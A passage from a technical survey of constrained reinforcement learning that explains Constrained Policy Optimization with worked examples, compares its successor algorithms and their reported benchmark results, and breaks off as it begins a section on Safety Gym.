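subject to J_c(π_k) + Σ ν_k(s) π(a | s) A_c(s, a) ≤ d

and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ.

All the averages are over states that the agent has just visited, so it can estimate them from a batch of episodes run with the current policy.

### One update in two dimensions

For a neural network this problem is still too hard to solve directly, so CPO approximates it near the current parameters. Let u be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the reward surrogate, b the gradient of the cost surrogate, and Δ = J_c(π_k) − d the amount by which the current policy exceeds the budget. Reward and cost become linear in u. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at u = 0, so its leading term is quadratic, with a matrix H of second derivatives (the Hessian). The problem is now

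maximise g·u subject to Δ + b·u ≤ 0 and ½ u·Hu ≤ δ.

Each constraint has a multiplier. Write λ for the cost multiplier, as before, and κ for that of the trust region. The Lagrangian is

g·u − λ(Δ + b·u) − κ(½ u·Hu − δ),

and setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = H⁻¹(g − λb)/κ.

The vector g − λb is the gradient of the penalised reward J_r − λJ_c, so CPO takes a trust-region step on this reward, as a Lagrangian method could. However, CPO computes a new λ for each update instead of adjusting the old one, choosing the value that brings the predicted cost to the budget.

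With one cost, the multipliers have a closed form. Define three numbers, G = g·H⁻¹g, B = b·H⁻¹b and M = g·H⁻¹b. If the cost limit and the trust region both bind, then b·u = −Δ and u·Hu = 2δ. Substituting the formula for u into these two equations gives

κ = √[ (G − M²/B) / (2δ − Δ²/B) ] and λ = (M + κΔ)/B.

If the best step inside the trust region already keeps the predicted cost within the budget, then λ = 0 and κ = √(G/2δ), and the update is the TRPO step. With several costs there is no such formula, but the dual problem has only one unknown per cost plus one for the trust region, so it is far easier to solve than the original.

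An example with two policy parameters shows how the step depends on the budget. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = ½, so the trust region is a circle of radius 1. Let the reward gradient be (1, 1) and the cost gradient be (1, 0), so increasing the first parameter raises both reward and cost, while increasing the second raises only reward. Then G = 2, M = 1 and B = 1.

| Current cost relative to the budget | λ | Step u | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
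|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 under | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | +1.41 | +0.71 |
| 0.5 under | 0.42 | (0.5, 0.87) | +1.37 | +0.5 |
| At the limit | 1 | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| 0.5 over | 1.58 | (−0.5, 0.87) | +0.37 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 over | none | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

When the cost is at the limit, κ and λ are both 1, so the step is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). This step gains as much reward as possible without changing the cost. When the cost is half a unit over the limit, κ is √(1/0.75) = 1.15 and λ is 1.58, and the step gives up some reward to bring the predicted cost back to the limit in one update.

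From 1.5 units over, no step of length 1 can reach the budget. In general this happens when Δ is positive and Δ²/B exceeds 2δ. CPO then drops the reward from the problem and takes the *recovery step*

u = −√(2δ/B) H⁻¹b,

which reduces the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows. Here it is (−1, 0). The next update would start 0.5 over and take the step in the row above, if the predictions hold. Achiam and colleagues justify the direction as a limit. As the part of the trust region that satisfies the cost constraint shrinks to a point, the ordinary step turns towards it, and in the example the step at 0.99 over budget is already (−0.99, 0.14).

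When a policy is well under budget, λ = 0 and the cost does not affect its update. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) gives two reasons why CPO in practice tends to oscillate around its limit with large overshoots: the constraint affects the update only when the policy is already close to the boundary, and the estimated cost advantages are noisy.

### Conjugate gradients and the line search

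The formulas need H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. The largest policy network that Achiam and colleagues trained has about 9,000 parameters, so its H has some 80 million entries, and inverting it at every update would take a great deal of computation. CPO follows TRPO and uses the *conjugate gradient* method, which solves Hy = g and Hy = b approximately using products of H with vectors. CPO can compute each product without forming H itself. Once it has both solutions, G, M and B are ordinary dot products.

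Each update still takes more computation than a PPO update. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that every conjugate gradient iteration needs one of these products, and that the computation required grows with the size of the policy and of the batch. CPO also has to solve a second system for the cost gradient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian but more complex to implement.

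The computed step solves a problem built from linear and quadratic approximations, so it may violate the original limits. A *backtracking line search* tries the full step, then progressively shorter ones. For each, it recomputes the surrogates and the KL divergence on the batch without the approximations, and it accepts the first step that passes. In TRPO, a step passes if it improves the reward surrogate and keeps the divergence within δ, and the agent keeps its old policy if no step passes. CPO's search also checks the predicted cost. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* reports that without the line search, TRPO occasionally takes large steps that cause a catastrophic loss of performance.

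When a policy is over budget, the search has to use a weaker check and accept a step that lowers the predicted cost without bringing it within budget. In the example where the policy is 0.5 over, half the step leaves the predicted cost 0.25 over. If the search required the predicted cost to be within budget, it would reject every shortened step.

The line search uses the same batch as the rest of the update. It detects errors in the linear and quadratic approximations, but it does not correct errors from using the old policy's state distribution in the surrogate or from an unrepresentative batch.

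The usual advantage estimator has a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the sampled run it uses before relying on the critic. Achiam and colleagues found that a setting of 1 for the cost advantages, which uses the whole run, made the estimated cost gradient far too large on the more complex robots. The algorithm then took unsafe steps, because an overestimated gradient makes a small correction look sufficient. If the estimate of b in the example were (2, 0), a policy 0.5 over budget would move the first parameter by only −0.25 and remove half of its excess. They used a setting of 0.5 on those robots, and 0.92 worked nearly as well.

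### What the guarantee allows

The trust region limits T, the average change in action probabilities, to at most √(δ/2). Putting this into the upper bound gives CPO's guarantee. If π_{k+1} solves the update problem exactly, then

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the last term is about 1,400. If the cost at each step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 under any policy, so the theorem allows an excess 14 times the largest possible total. The experiments used γ = 0.995, for which the allowed excess is about 5,600 and the largest possible total is 200. Their budgets were between 0.1 and 10.

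Setting ε = 1 is not especially harsh. The trust region permits an average change of 0.07 in the action probabilities. In a state where they change by that much, cost advantages of about 7 in size are enough to bring ε to 1, and advantages can be much larger when costs add up over a hundred steps. The trust region also limits only the average divergence, while ε is a maximum over all states. A policy may therefore change completely in a state it rarely visits, which can make ε large while using little of δ.

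A small enough δ makes the guarantee informative. With ε fixed at 1, reducing the allowance from 1,400 to 1 requires a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. A policy that chooses evenly between two actions could then raise the probability of either one only from 50% to 50.005%. In practice, ε also shrinks as the policy changes less. If it shrinks in proportion to √δ, a δ of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ is enough, but that is still 1,400 times smaller than the value in the experiments.

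Achiam and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Before presenting CPO, they derive an update that subtracts the worst-case error from the available budget. This update provably never violates the constraint or reduces reward, provided that the initial policy is feasible. Its steps would be very small for discount factors close to 1, so they replace the subtraction with a trust region, which allows larger steps but also constraint violations.

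Part of the looseness comes from the proof rather than the algorithm. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, observe that TRPO and its variants perform best with γ close to 1, where the older bounds are uninformative. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the guarantee becomes trivial as γ approaches 1 and derives a separate guarantee for long-run average reward.

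Dai and Gluzman replace one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with a coefficient for how strongly the visited states respond to a change in the transitions. If the starting state soon stops affecting the distribution of later states, this coefficient stays small no matter how close γ is to 1. They state the result for reward, but the same steps work for cost. For the delivery robot, the coefficient is between 0.7 and 1.4, while 1/(1 − γ) is 10. The upper bound on the cost of the policy that delivers 5% of the time falls from 0.059 to 0.033, close to the true cost of 0.032, and the bound for the bold policy falls from 11.8 to 2.15. However, the coefficient depends on the transitions under the new policy, which are unknown during learning.

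The original bound still has practical uses. It measures the excess from d rather than from the previous policy's cost, so the permitted excess does not build up from one update to the next. Designers can also use it to choose δ and the horizon, since a smaller δ reduces the worst case and a longer horizon raises it steeply. Earlier bounds depended on the largest policy change in any state, which nobody can measure from samples. Achiam and colleagues' version depends on the average change over visited states, which trust-region algorithms already limited in practice. Ordinary Lagrangian methods have no such bound for the policies they produce during training.

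The theorem does not apply to recovery steps, because they are not solutions to the update problem. The companion guarantee, which limits how much reward an update can lose, relies on the option of leaving the policy unchanged, and that option is not allowed when the current policy is over budget. In the two-parameter example, the update lowers the predicted reward of every policy that is more than 0.71 over budget.

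Both guarantees also assume that advantages and costs are known exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends CPO to limits on the probability of a high-cost run. Tangri and Calliess note that their bounds, like CPO's, ignore estimation error and are loose when the discount factor is near 1.

### Cost shaping

Because of all these approximations, Achiam and colleagues build in a safety margin. They constrain a larger cost,

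c⁺ = c + (predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon),

where c is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. A small separate network makes the prediction, looking 5 or 20 steps ahead depending on the task, and the algorithm retrains it at every iteration on what the agent has just experienced. In one task they multiplied the prediction by 0.01 before adding it.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* calls this *cost shaping*, although it is not potential-based and deliberately changes the problem. The added term is never negative, so a policy that keeps the total of c⁺ within the budget also keeps the total of c within it. However, predicted danger uses up some of the budget even though it may never occur. Shaping also makes the cost easier to learn from, because the agent receives a signal as it approaches an unsafe state, not only when it enters one.

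### Circle and Gather

The experiments used two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running fast along a circle 10 or 15 units in radius, but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip 5 or 6 units wide through the middle. There are no walls, so only the cost marks the edge of the strip. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

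Three simulated agents took part: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The humanoid did not attempt Gather.

| Task | Budget | Steps per episode | Look-ahead for cost shaping | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 5 steps | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 20 steps | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 20 steps | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | none | 5 |
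| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 20 steps | 10 |

Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the cost limit in these tasks, so the limit did restrict the agents. CPO kept the cost approximately within the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks.

Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with a primal-dual baseline that learns its multiplier λ by the ordinary gradient update. They gave the baseline the same trust-region steps and line search as CPO, so the two differed only in how they set λ. The baseline usually ended with a feasible policy but did not consistently satisfy the constraints during training. In Ant-Circle, it stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In the point-mass tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the agent within the limit but could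 substantially reduce its reward. CPO controlled the cost better without giving up reward.

This comparison is good evidence for recomputing λ at every update, since little else differed. It is less conclusive about primal-dual methods in general, because Achiam and colleagues tried only two step sizes for the multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one, 0.01. Their baseline also lacked the damping that Stooke and colleagues later added.

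In every task except Point-Gather, the main results are scored on the total shaped cost c⁺, because the algorithms constrained that total. A cost curve that settles on the limit therefore shows that CPO controls the quantity it is given. The original cost, which the designer cares about, is lower, but the size of the difference can't be read from those curves. A separate comparison scored on the original cost provides some of this information. With shaping, the agents generally kept closer to the true limit, and the margin almost completely covered CPO's approximation errors. Without shaping, CPO narrowly failed to satisfy the constraint.

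The curves are also averages over five or ten training runs, and averaging can hide swings in single runs, as it did for Moskovitz and colleagues' walker. This may partly explain why the oscillation that Milosevic and colleagues describe is hard to see in the 2017 results.

The last experiment compared CPO with TRPO trained on reward minus a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 per unit of shaped cost. In Ant-Circle, agents trained with a penalty of 1 maximised reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, they avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. This switch between extremes resembles the two-state example. A penalty between 1 and 5 might have worked, but looking for one would have taken more training runs, whereas CPO found a suitable λ in a single run.

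All five tasks came from CPO's developers, and each had a single cost. Two years later, Achiam helped build a broader set of tests called Safety Gym. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam writes that those tests exposed the limits of CPO and inspired a shift to the PID Lagrangian methods he developed with Stooke and Abbeel. CPO remains a standard point of comparison. *CSPO* (2026), for example, tests a new algorithm against eleven existing ones, including CPO.

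## Simpler policy updates after CPO: projection, first-order and barrier methods

CPO needs second-order information about the policy at every update, relies on several layers of approximation, and stops improving the reward when the policy violates the constraint by too much. Its successors each remove at least one of these drawbacks. PCPO has no separate recovery step, FOCOPS and CUP use only ordinary gradients, and a group of penalty methods adds the constraint to the objective, so that slightly modified PPO code can optimise it. Most of the evidence that these methods train better agents comes from developers testing their own algorithms, so it is weaker than the number of published improvements suggests.

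Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, attribute CPO's errors to sampling, its linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. These errors can make the policy violate the cost constraint, and CPO then needs further updates, each with its own batch of data, to satisfy it again.

### PCPO: improve, then project

Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) splits each update in two. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first take an ordinary TRPO step, which ignores the cost, and then move to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the budget. In the notation of the CPO update, the total change in the parameters is

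u = s H⁻¹g − max(0, (sM + Δ)/B) H⁻¹b, with s = √(2δ/G).

The subtracted term is the projection. It is zero if the TRPO step already keeps the predicted cost within the budget.

In the earlier example with two policy parameters, the TRPO step is always (0.71, 0.71). When the cost is at the limit, the projection removes the first component and leaves (0, 0.71). CPO takes the step (0, 1) from the same position and gains more reward, because it moves all the way to the edge of the trust region in the direction that adds no cost.

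PCPO does better when the policy is far over budget. When the policy is 1.5 over, CPO ignores the reward and takes the recovery step (−1, 0), which leaves the policy 0.5 over. PCPO takes (−1.5, 0.71), which includes the reward step and brings the predicted cost down to the budget in one update. However, this step's KL divergence is 2.75 times what the trust region allows, so the predictions it relies on are less reliable.

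The theory has the same trade-off. PCPO's worst-case violation from a feasible policy is the same as CPO's. For a policy that is over budget by Δ, Yang and colleagues prove the same bound with δ replaced by δ + Δ²/(2B), so the guarantee weakens as Δ grows. CPO's theorem does not cover its recovery steps.

PCPO can define the nearest policy by KL divergence between action probabilities or by distance between parameters. The bounds apply to the KL version. The parameter version replaces H⁻¹b in the projection with b, and which version converges better depends on the largest and smallest singular values of H. With several costs, PCPO projects onto each constraint set in turn. PCPO removes the recovery step, but every version still needs second-order computation because the TRPO step uses conjugate gradients.

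### FOCOPS: find the best policy, then fit the network

First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) starts from the same update problem as CPO but initially drops the requirement that a neural network represent the policy. The policy can then assign any probabilities to the actions in each state. The predicted reward and cost are linear in these probabilities, and the KL divergence is convex in them. If the current policy is also feasible, the duality gap is zero, so the limits on cost and KL divergence can be replaced by penalties weighted by Lagrange multipliers.

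Write λ for the price of cost and κ for the price of KL divergence. Once both limits have prices, the problem splits into a separate one for each state s, which is to choose the probabilities π(a | s) that maximise

Σₐ π(a | s) [ A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a) − κ log( π(a | s)/π_k(a | s) ) ],

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With ζ as the multiplier of that last condition, setting the derivative with respect to π(a | s) to zero gives

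A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a) − κ log( π(a | s)/π_k(a | s) ) − κ + ζ = 0.

Solving for π(a | s) gives the best policy,

π*(a | s) = π_k(a | s) exp( (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a))/κ ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's advantage under the penalised reward. A small κ concentrates the policy on the best action, and a large κ changes it little.

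The two-state agent moves from L to R with probability 0.2. Moving has a reward advantage of 1.33 and a cost advantage of 0.67, while staying has −0.33 and −0.17. With κ = 1, the reweighting raises the probability of moving to 0.37 if λ = 1 and lowers it to 0.10 if λ = 3. At the optimal multiplier, λ = 2, the reward advantage and the weighted cost advantage cancel for both actions, so the policy does not change. The reweighting changes the policy gradually as λ varies, whereas maximising the penalised reward outright would switch it from always moving to always staying as λ passed 2.

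A network usually cannot represent π* exactly, so FOCOPS fits one to it by minimising the average KL divergence of π_θ from π*. Substituting the formula for π* turns the divergence in each state into

KL(π_θ, π_k) − (1/κ) Σₐ π_θ(a | s) (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) + log Z(s).

The last term does not depend on θ, so computing the gradient does not require Z(s). The remaining loss is a penalised policy gradient objective with an extra penalty for moving away from the old policy, and ordinary gradient descent on the existing batch can minimise it. FOCOPS also leaves out any sampled state where the divergence exceeds δ, and stops the update when the average divergence exceeds δ.

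The prices are harder to find. Their exact values minimise a function that contains log Z(s), which is a high-dimensional integral for a robot with many joints. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep κ fixed, at a value they chose by trial, and adjust λ by gradient steps. The exact gradient for λ includes the predicted change in cost under π*. They set this term to zero, because π* is close to π_k and the average advantage under π_k is zero, and this leaves

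λ ← λ + η(J_c(π_k) − d), kept between 0 and a maximum.

This is the ordinary Lagrangian update. CPO uses the omitted term to predict a violation and correct it before it happens. Without that term, the practical version of FOCOPS reacts to costs the agent has already incurred. CPO's worst-case bound still applies to π* with the exact multipliers, but not to the fitted network. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) accordingly classify FOCOPS as a primal-dual method in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

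The theory also assumes that the starting policy is feasible. In two of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the first policy exceeded the cost limit, and the rising multiplier brought the cost down after some iterations.

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) introduces Constrained Update Projection (CUP), which follows PCPO's order of steps but relies on gradients, as FOCOPS does. CUP first improves the reward with a PPO-like objective. It then searches for a policy close to the improved one while penalising predicted cost, weighted by a learned multiplier. This second step is a projection, which PCPO computes from a formula and CUP approximates by gradient descent, without needing H. The projected policy meets the cost budget only if the multiplier is right.

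### Barriers and penalties on the predicted cost

Another way to simplify the update is to replace the constraint with a penalty in the objective. An exact penalty on the excess, max(0, J_c − d), has the right optimum but no equivalent single-step reward, as explained in the section on penalties. CPO's surrogate makes such a reward unnecessary. It predicts J_c for a new policy from the current batch and has a gradient, so the algorithm can penalise the predicted excess directly.

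Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO, 2020) adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward:

maximise J_r + (1/t) log(d − J_c).

The barrier falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so the optimal policy's cost is always strictly below the budget. In the two-state example, the objective is 0.5 + 2m + (1/t) log(1/4 − m), where m is the expected discounted number of moves, and its maximum is at m = 1/4 − 1/(2t). With t = 10, the agent has a cost of 0.20 and a reward of 0.9, compared with a reward of 1.0 at the constrained optimum. A larger t reduces this loss but moves the optimum closer to the budget, where a small error in the estimated cost can put the policy over it.

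The logarithm is undefined for a policy over budget, so IPO must start with a feasible policy and stay feasible. Dai and colleagues object that practical training cannot meet this condition. Even if the policy is within budget, an unlucky batch can put its estimated cost above the budget, and the implementation then needs another update rule.

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O, 2022) uses the exact penalty, with PPO's clipping on both the reward and the cost. It works from any starting policy. Its penalized problem has the same optimum as the constrained problem if the penalty weight is larger than the optimal multiplier, which is 2 in the two-state example. A very large weight is safe in theory, but it multiplies the errors in the estimated cost. The penalty has no effect below the budget, so the update direction can change abruptly when the cost reaches the budget.

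Dai and colleagues' own algorithm, Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. For one cost, writing x = J_c − d for the excess, it maximises

J_r − (σ/2) [ max(0, x + λ/σ)² − (λ/σ)² ],

and then replaces λ with max(0, λ + σx). This is the classical augmented Lagrangian, applied to the surrogates. Its penalty begins at x = −λ/σ, before the cost reaches the budget.

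The quadratic term removes the tie that kept the ordinary Lagrangian method cycling in the two-state example. For a given λ, the best policy now has m = 1/4 + (2 − λ)/σ. With σ = 10 and λ = 0, m is 0.45, and the update raises λ to 2. The next policy has m = 1/4, the constrained optimum, and λ stays at 2. The example shows why the extra term damps oscillation, although real problems are not linear in this way and the network works with estimates.

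Dai and colleagues prove that the augmented problem and the constrained update have the same feasible optimal solutions when σ is above some finite value. The algorithm starts with a modest σ and multiplies it by a constant whenever violations remain too large.

*e-COP* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quadratic term for episodes of fixed length. Most of the algorithms in this section assume an endless discounted problem, where a stationary policy is enough, but with a deadline the best policy may depend on the time step. Suppose the two-state agent has three steps, no discounting and the same budget of 1/4. Moving at the first step earns 3 in total and moving at the last step earns 1, at the same cost. The best policy moves at the first step with probability 1/3 and never afterwards, for an expected reward of 1.5. The best stationary policy moves with probability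 0.126 at every step and earns 1.27.

The e-COP algorithm therefore has a separate policy for each time step. It is based on a version of the performance-difference identity that sums the old policy's advantages over the steps of an episode, with a separate advantage function for each step. e-COP avoids inverting a Hessian, which is a saving only over CPO and related second-order methods. Agnihotri and colleagues also claim this improvement over P3O and PPO, but PPO does not invert a Hessian, and Dai and colleagues describe P3O as a first-order method.

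### Alternating steps and a reshaped trust region

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, needs neither a multiplier nor a penalty. It estimates the current policy's cost before each update, then takes a step based on either the reward or the cost alone. The step raises the reward if the estimated cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, and lowers the cost otherwise.

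In the two-parameter example, with no tolerance and a policy exactly at the limit, the reward step (0.71, 0.71) puts the policy 0.71 over budget. The cost step (−1, 0) then leaves it 0.29 under, with the second parameter still 0.71 higher than at the start. The method has no multiplier that can lag behind, but its policies keep crossing the limit unless the steps are small. For finite problems in which the policy has a separate entry for every state and action, both the loss of reward and the violation provably shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. This result applies to a policy drawn at random from the reward-improving iterations, so it does not guarantee that every policy along the way is feasible.

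Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), the algorithm that Milosevic and colleagues proposed in *Embedding Safety into RL*, keeps the second-order machinery and changes the shape of the trust region. It measures the distance between policies by

KL divergence + β × (a barrier term that grows as the budget runs out).

*CSPO* explains in its review of earlier methods that the barrier term is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. If that function is, for example, the negative logarithm of the remaining budget, the term is q − 1 − log q, where q is the fraction of the remaining budget that the new policy leaves unused. This is infinite at q = 0, so no policy in the trust region can exhaust the budget. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, a single update can use at most about 13% of what remains. A policy that keeps moving towards the limit therefore slows down as it approaches, whereas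 the limit doesn't affect CPO's updates until one would cross it.

The trust region excludes infeasible policies only if their costs are known. In practice, C-TRPO uses the current policy's advantages to estimate the change in cost, so it has the same prediction errors as CPO. If the policy goes over budget, C-TRPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost within an ordinary KL trust region.

### CSPO: scaling the correction

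CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, 2026) returns to the quadratic penalty and adjusts it for how strongly the cost responds to the parameters. If the policy is over budget by x and the gradient of the cost is b, the shortest change in the parameters that removes the predicted excess is

−x b/‖b‖², which has length x/‖b‖.

The correction should therefore be shorter when the cost is steeper, but the gradient of an unscaled quadratic penalty gets longer. With an excess of x = 0.5 and a cost gradient of b = (10, 0), the shortest correction has length 0.05, while the gradient of x²/2 has length 5. With b = (0.1, 0), the correction has length 5 and the penalty gradient 0.05. A penalty coefficient of 1 would thus be 100 times too strong in the first case and 100 times too weak in the second.

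CSPO adds the scaled penalty

(α/2) max(0, x)²/‖b‖²

to PPO-Lagrangian's loss, where α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the excess to correct. The effective multiplier is then λ + αx/‖b‖² when the policy is over budget, and λ otherwise. It rises as soon as a violation appears, and the ordinary multiplier can catch up more slowly. The penalty and its gradient are zero for every feasible policy, so the solutions still satisfy the same optimality conditions as before.

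In the two-state example, with m as the only parameter, α = 1 and the earlier multiplier step of 0.5, λ rises to 1.5 while the agent still always moves. The cost then falls from 0.75 to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, halving its excess over the budget each time. It approaches the budget without cycling, but every policy along the way exceeds the budget.

The calculation needs one extra gradient per batch. Because gradient estimates are noisy, the implementation clips the scaling factor and averages it over time. *CSPO* acknowledges that sparse or discontinuous costs can make the estimate unreliable. The best α depends on the task, so the experiments use 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. A version that sets α from the size of the violation controlled costs about as well but did not consistently improve the reward.

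| Algorithm | What each update solves | Feasible start | Guarantee under its assumptions | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | TRPO step, then projection onto the budget | Not needed | CPO's bound, looser when over budget | Conjugate gradients |
| FOCOPS | Exponential reweighting, then a fit | Assumed in theory | CPO's bound for π*, not for the network | Gradients |
| CUP | PPO-like step, then a projection with a multiplier | Not needed | Bound on the violation per update | Gradients |
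| IPO | Reward plus a logarithmic barrier | Needed | Near-optimal and inside the budget | Gradients |
| P3O | Reward minus a penalty on the excess | Not needed | Same optimum if the weight is large enough | Gradients |
| APPO | Lagrangian plus a quadratic term | Not needed | Same optimum at a finite σ | Gradients |
| e-COP | APPO's objective for each time step | Not needed | Same optimum under scaling assumptions | Gradients |
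| CRPO | Either a reward step or a cost step | Not needed | Error shrinks as 1/√T in finite problems | One ordinary policy update |
| C-TRPO | TRPO step with a barrier in the trust region | Needed, or recovery first | Feasible policies if costs are exact | Conjugate gradients |
| CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian loss plus a scaled penalty | Not needed | Same optimality conditions | Gradients, one extra per batch |

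### How well the reported gains hold up

Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over four tasks, two from the CPO paper and two traffic problems with fairness constraints. Later tests that used PCPO as a baseline did not show the same advantage. In Dai and colleagues' tests with a simulated humanoid, PCPO's reward was 511 and CPO's was 4,964, and both stayed within the cost limit. In *CSPO*'s tests on a similar task, PCPO's reward was 4,706 and CPO's was 6,213.

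Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six simulated robots, limiting their speed to half of what an unconstrained PPO agent reached, and trained each algorithm ten times. FOCOPS had the highest reward on five of the six, with costs close to the limit. On the four-legged Ant, it earned 1,830 compared with CPO's 1,406, and both were within the limit. In a version of CPO's Ant-Circle task with a limit of 50, FOCOPS earned 966 and CPO earned 391. FOCOPS was not very sensitive to its settings. Removing the cap on λ lowered performance by an average of 0.3%, and other values of κ lowered it by 7.4%.

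PPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid was the weakest baseline in that study, earning 471 compared with FOCOPS's 4,530. In *CSPO*'s comparison, which used a different cost limit, PPO-Lagrangian earned 6,415 and FOCOPS 5,296. The two algorithms minimise very similar losses, so the tenfold gap in the original study probably has more to do with how well PPO-Lagrangian was working there than with a flaw in the method.

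Dai and colleagues tested APPO on eight tasks. On seven of them, it had the highest or joint-highest average reward among the algorithms that stayed within the cost limit. On the humanoid task, its average reward was 4,989.2, which was 0.6 below PID control's. APPO's average costs were all within the limits, but some were very uncertain. On a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, its average cost was 23.9 against a limit of 25, with a 95% interval of ±52.3. Agnihotri and colleagues also report that e-COP was best or near-best on a range of tasks, after adapting the competing algorithms to fixed-length episodes.

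*CSPO* has the broadest comparison of the group, with twelve algorithms on nine tasks, five training runs each and a cost limit of 25. It reports the best reward within the limit on all four navigation tasks, but some of the margins are small. When a point robot had to reach a goal, CSPO earned 23.8 and APPO 23.1, with overlapping confidence intervals. On HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 2,008, while FOCOPS, PID control, C-TRPO and EPO (a 2024 method that trains a network to set the penalty) all earned more without exceeding the limit. FOCOPS earned the most of these, with 2,871.

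The clearer result is that, after a violation, CSPO returned to the budget faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks. It took 3.1 epochs instead of 7.1 in the point robot's goal task and 5.2 instead of 14.0 on Ant, where an epoch is 20,000 steps of experience. APPO recovered faster still on Ant, HalfCheetah and the humanoid. Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. In the point robot's button task, CSPO averaged 104 violations and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 83.

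The same comparison includes the two algorithms designed to keep policies strictly inside the budget. IPO's average cost was above the limit on eight of the nine tasks. C-TRPO stayed within the limit on all five locomotion tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, reaching 34.8 on one. Evidently, a barrier on an estimated cost does not keep the true cost below the limit, which is consistent with the theory because the theory assumes accurate costs.

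All these results come from developers who ran the competing algorithms themselves, and the baseline results vary widely between papers. Dai and colleagues and *CSPO* both test the point robot's goal task with a cost limit of 25, but in different versions of the simulator. CPO's average cost was 89.4 in Dai and colleagues' study and 26.9 in *CSPO*. In the same order, PCPO's reward was 3.1 and 19.8, and FOCOPS's was 22.8 and 15.6. These differences are much larger than most of the improvements the papers claim, so any one paper's ranking is weak evidence about which update rule is best.

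## Safety Gym and later benchmarks

Benchmarks make results from different papers easier to compare by providing fixed tasks, each with a separate reward and cost. Some also include a library that runs many algorithms in the same code. Later benchmarks followed the pattern of Safety Gym (2019), in whose experiments Lagrangian methods kept to the cost budget better than CPO, reversing an earlier finding. Later comparisons suggest that implementation can affect results as much as the choice of algorithm.

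### Robots, tasks and hazards

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration, meaning learning by trial and error without unacceptable harm. They built Safety Gym because existing papers used different environments and measures. It has 18 environments with a cost and 9 without, and each combines one of three robots with one of three tasks.

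The Point robot moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels that it must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk as well as do the task. In Goal, the robot drives to a marked spot, which then moves. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a marked spot. The robot also earns some reward for getting closer to its target.

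The robot can incur a cost from five kinds of object: hazards (circles on the ground with no physical effect), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. It detects them with simulated lidar that senses each kind of object separately. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. Level 2 environments have more of these objects than level 1 environments.

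The cost of a step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues limited the average undiscounted cost per episode to 25, so a robot within the limit can act unsafely in an average of 2.5% of steps. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment.

They measured three things:

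- the final policy's average reward per episode
- the final policy's average cost per episode
- the *cost rate*, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps.

A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost of a training episode was exactly at the limit. In the Safety Gym ranking, any agent over the limit is worse than any agent within it. Between two agents within the limit, one is better only if it has a higher reward or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

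### CPO's result in Safety Gym

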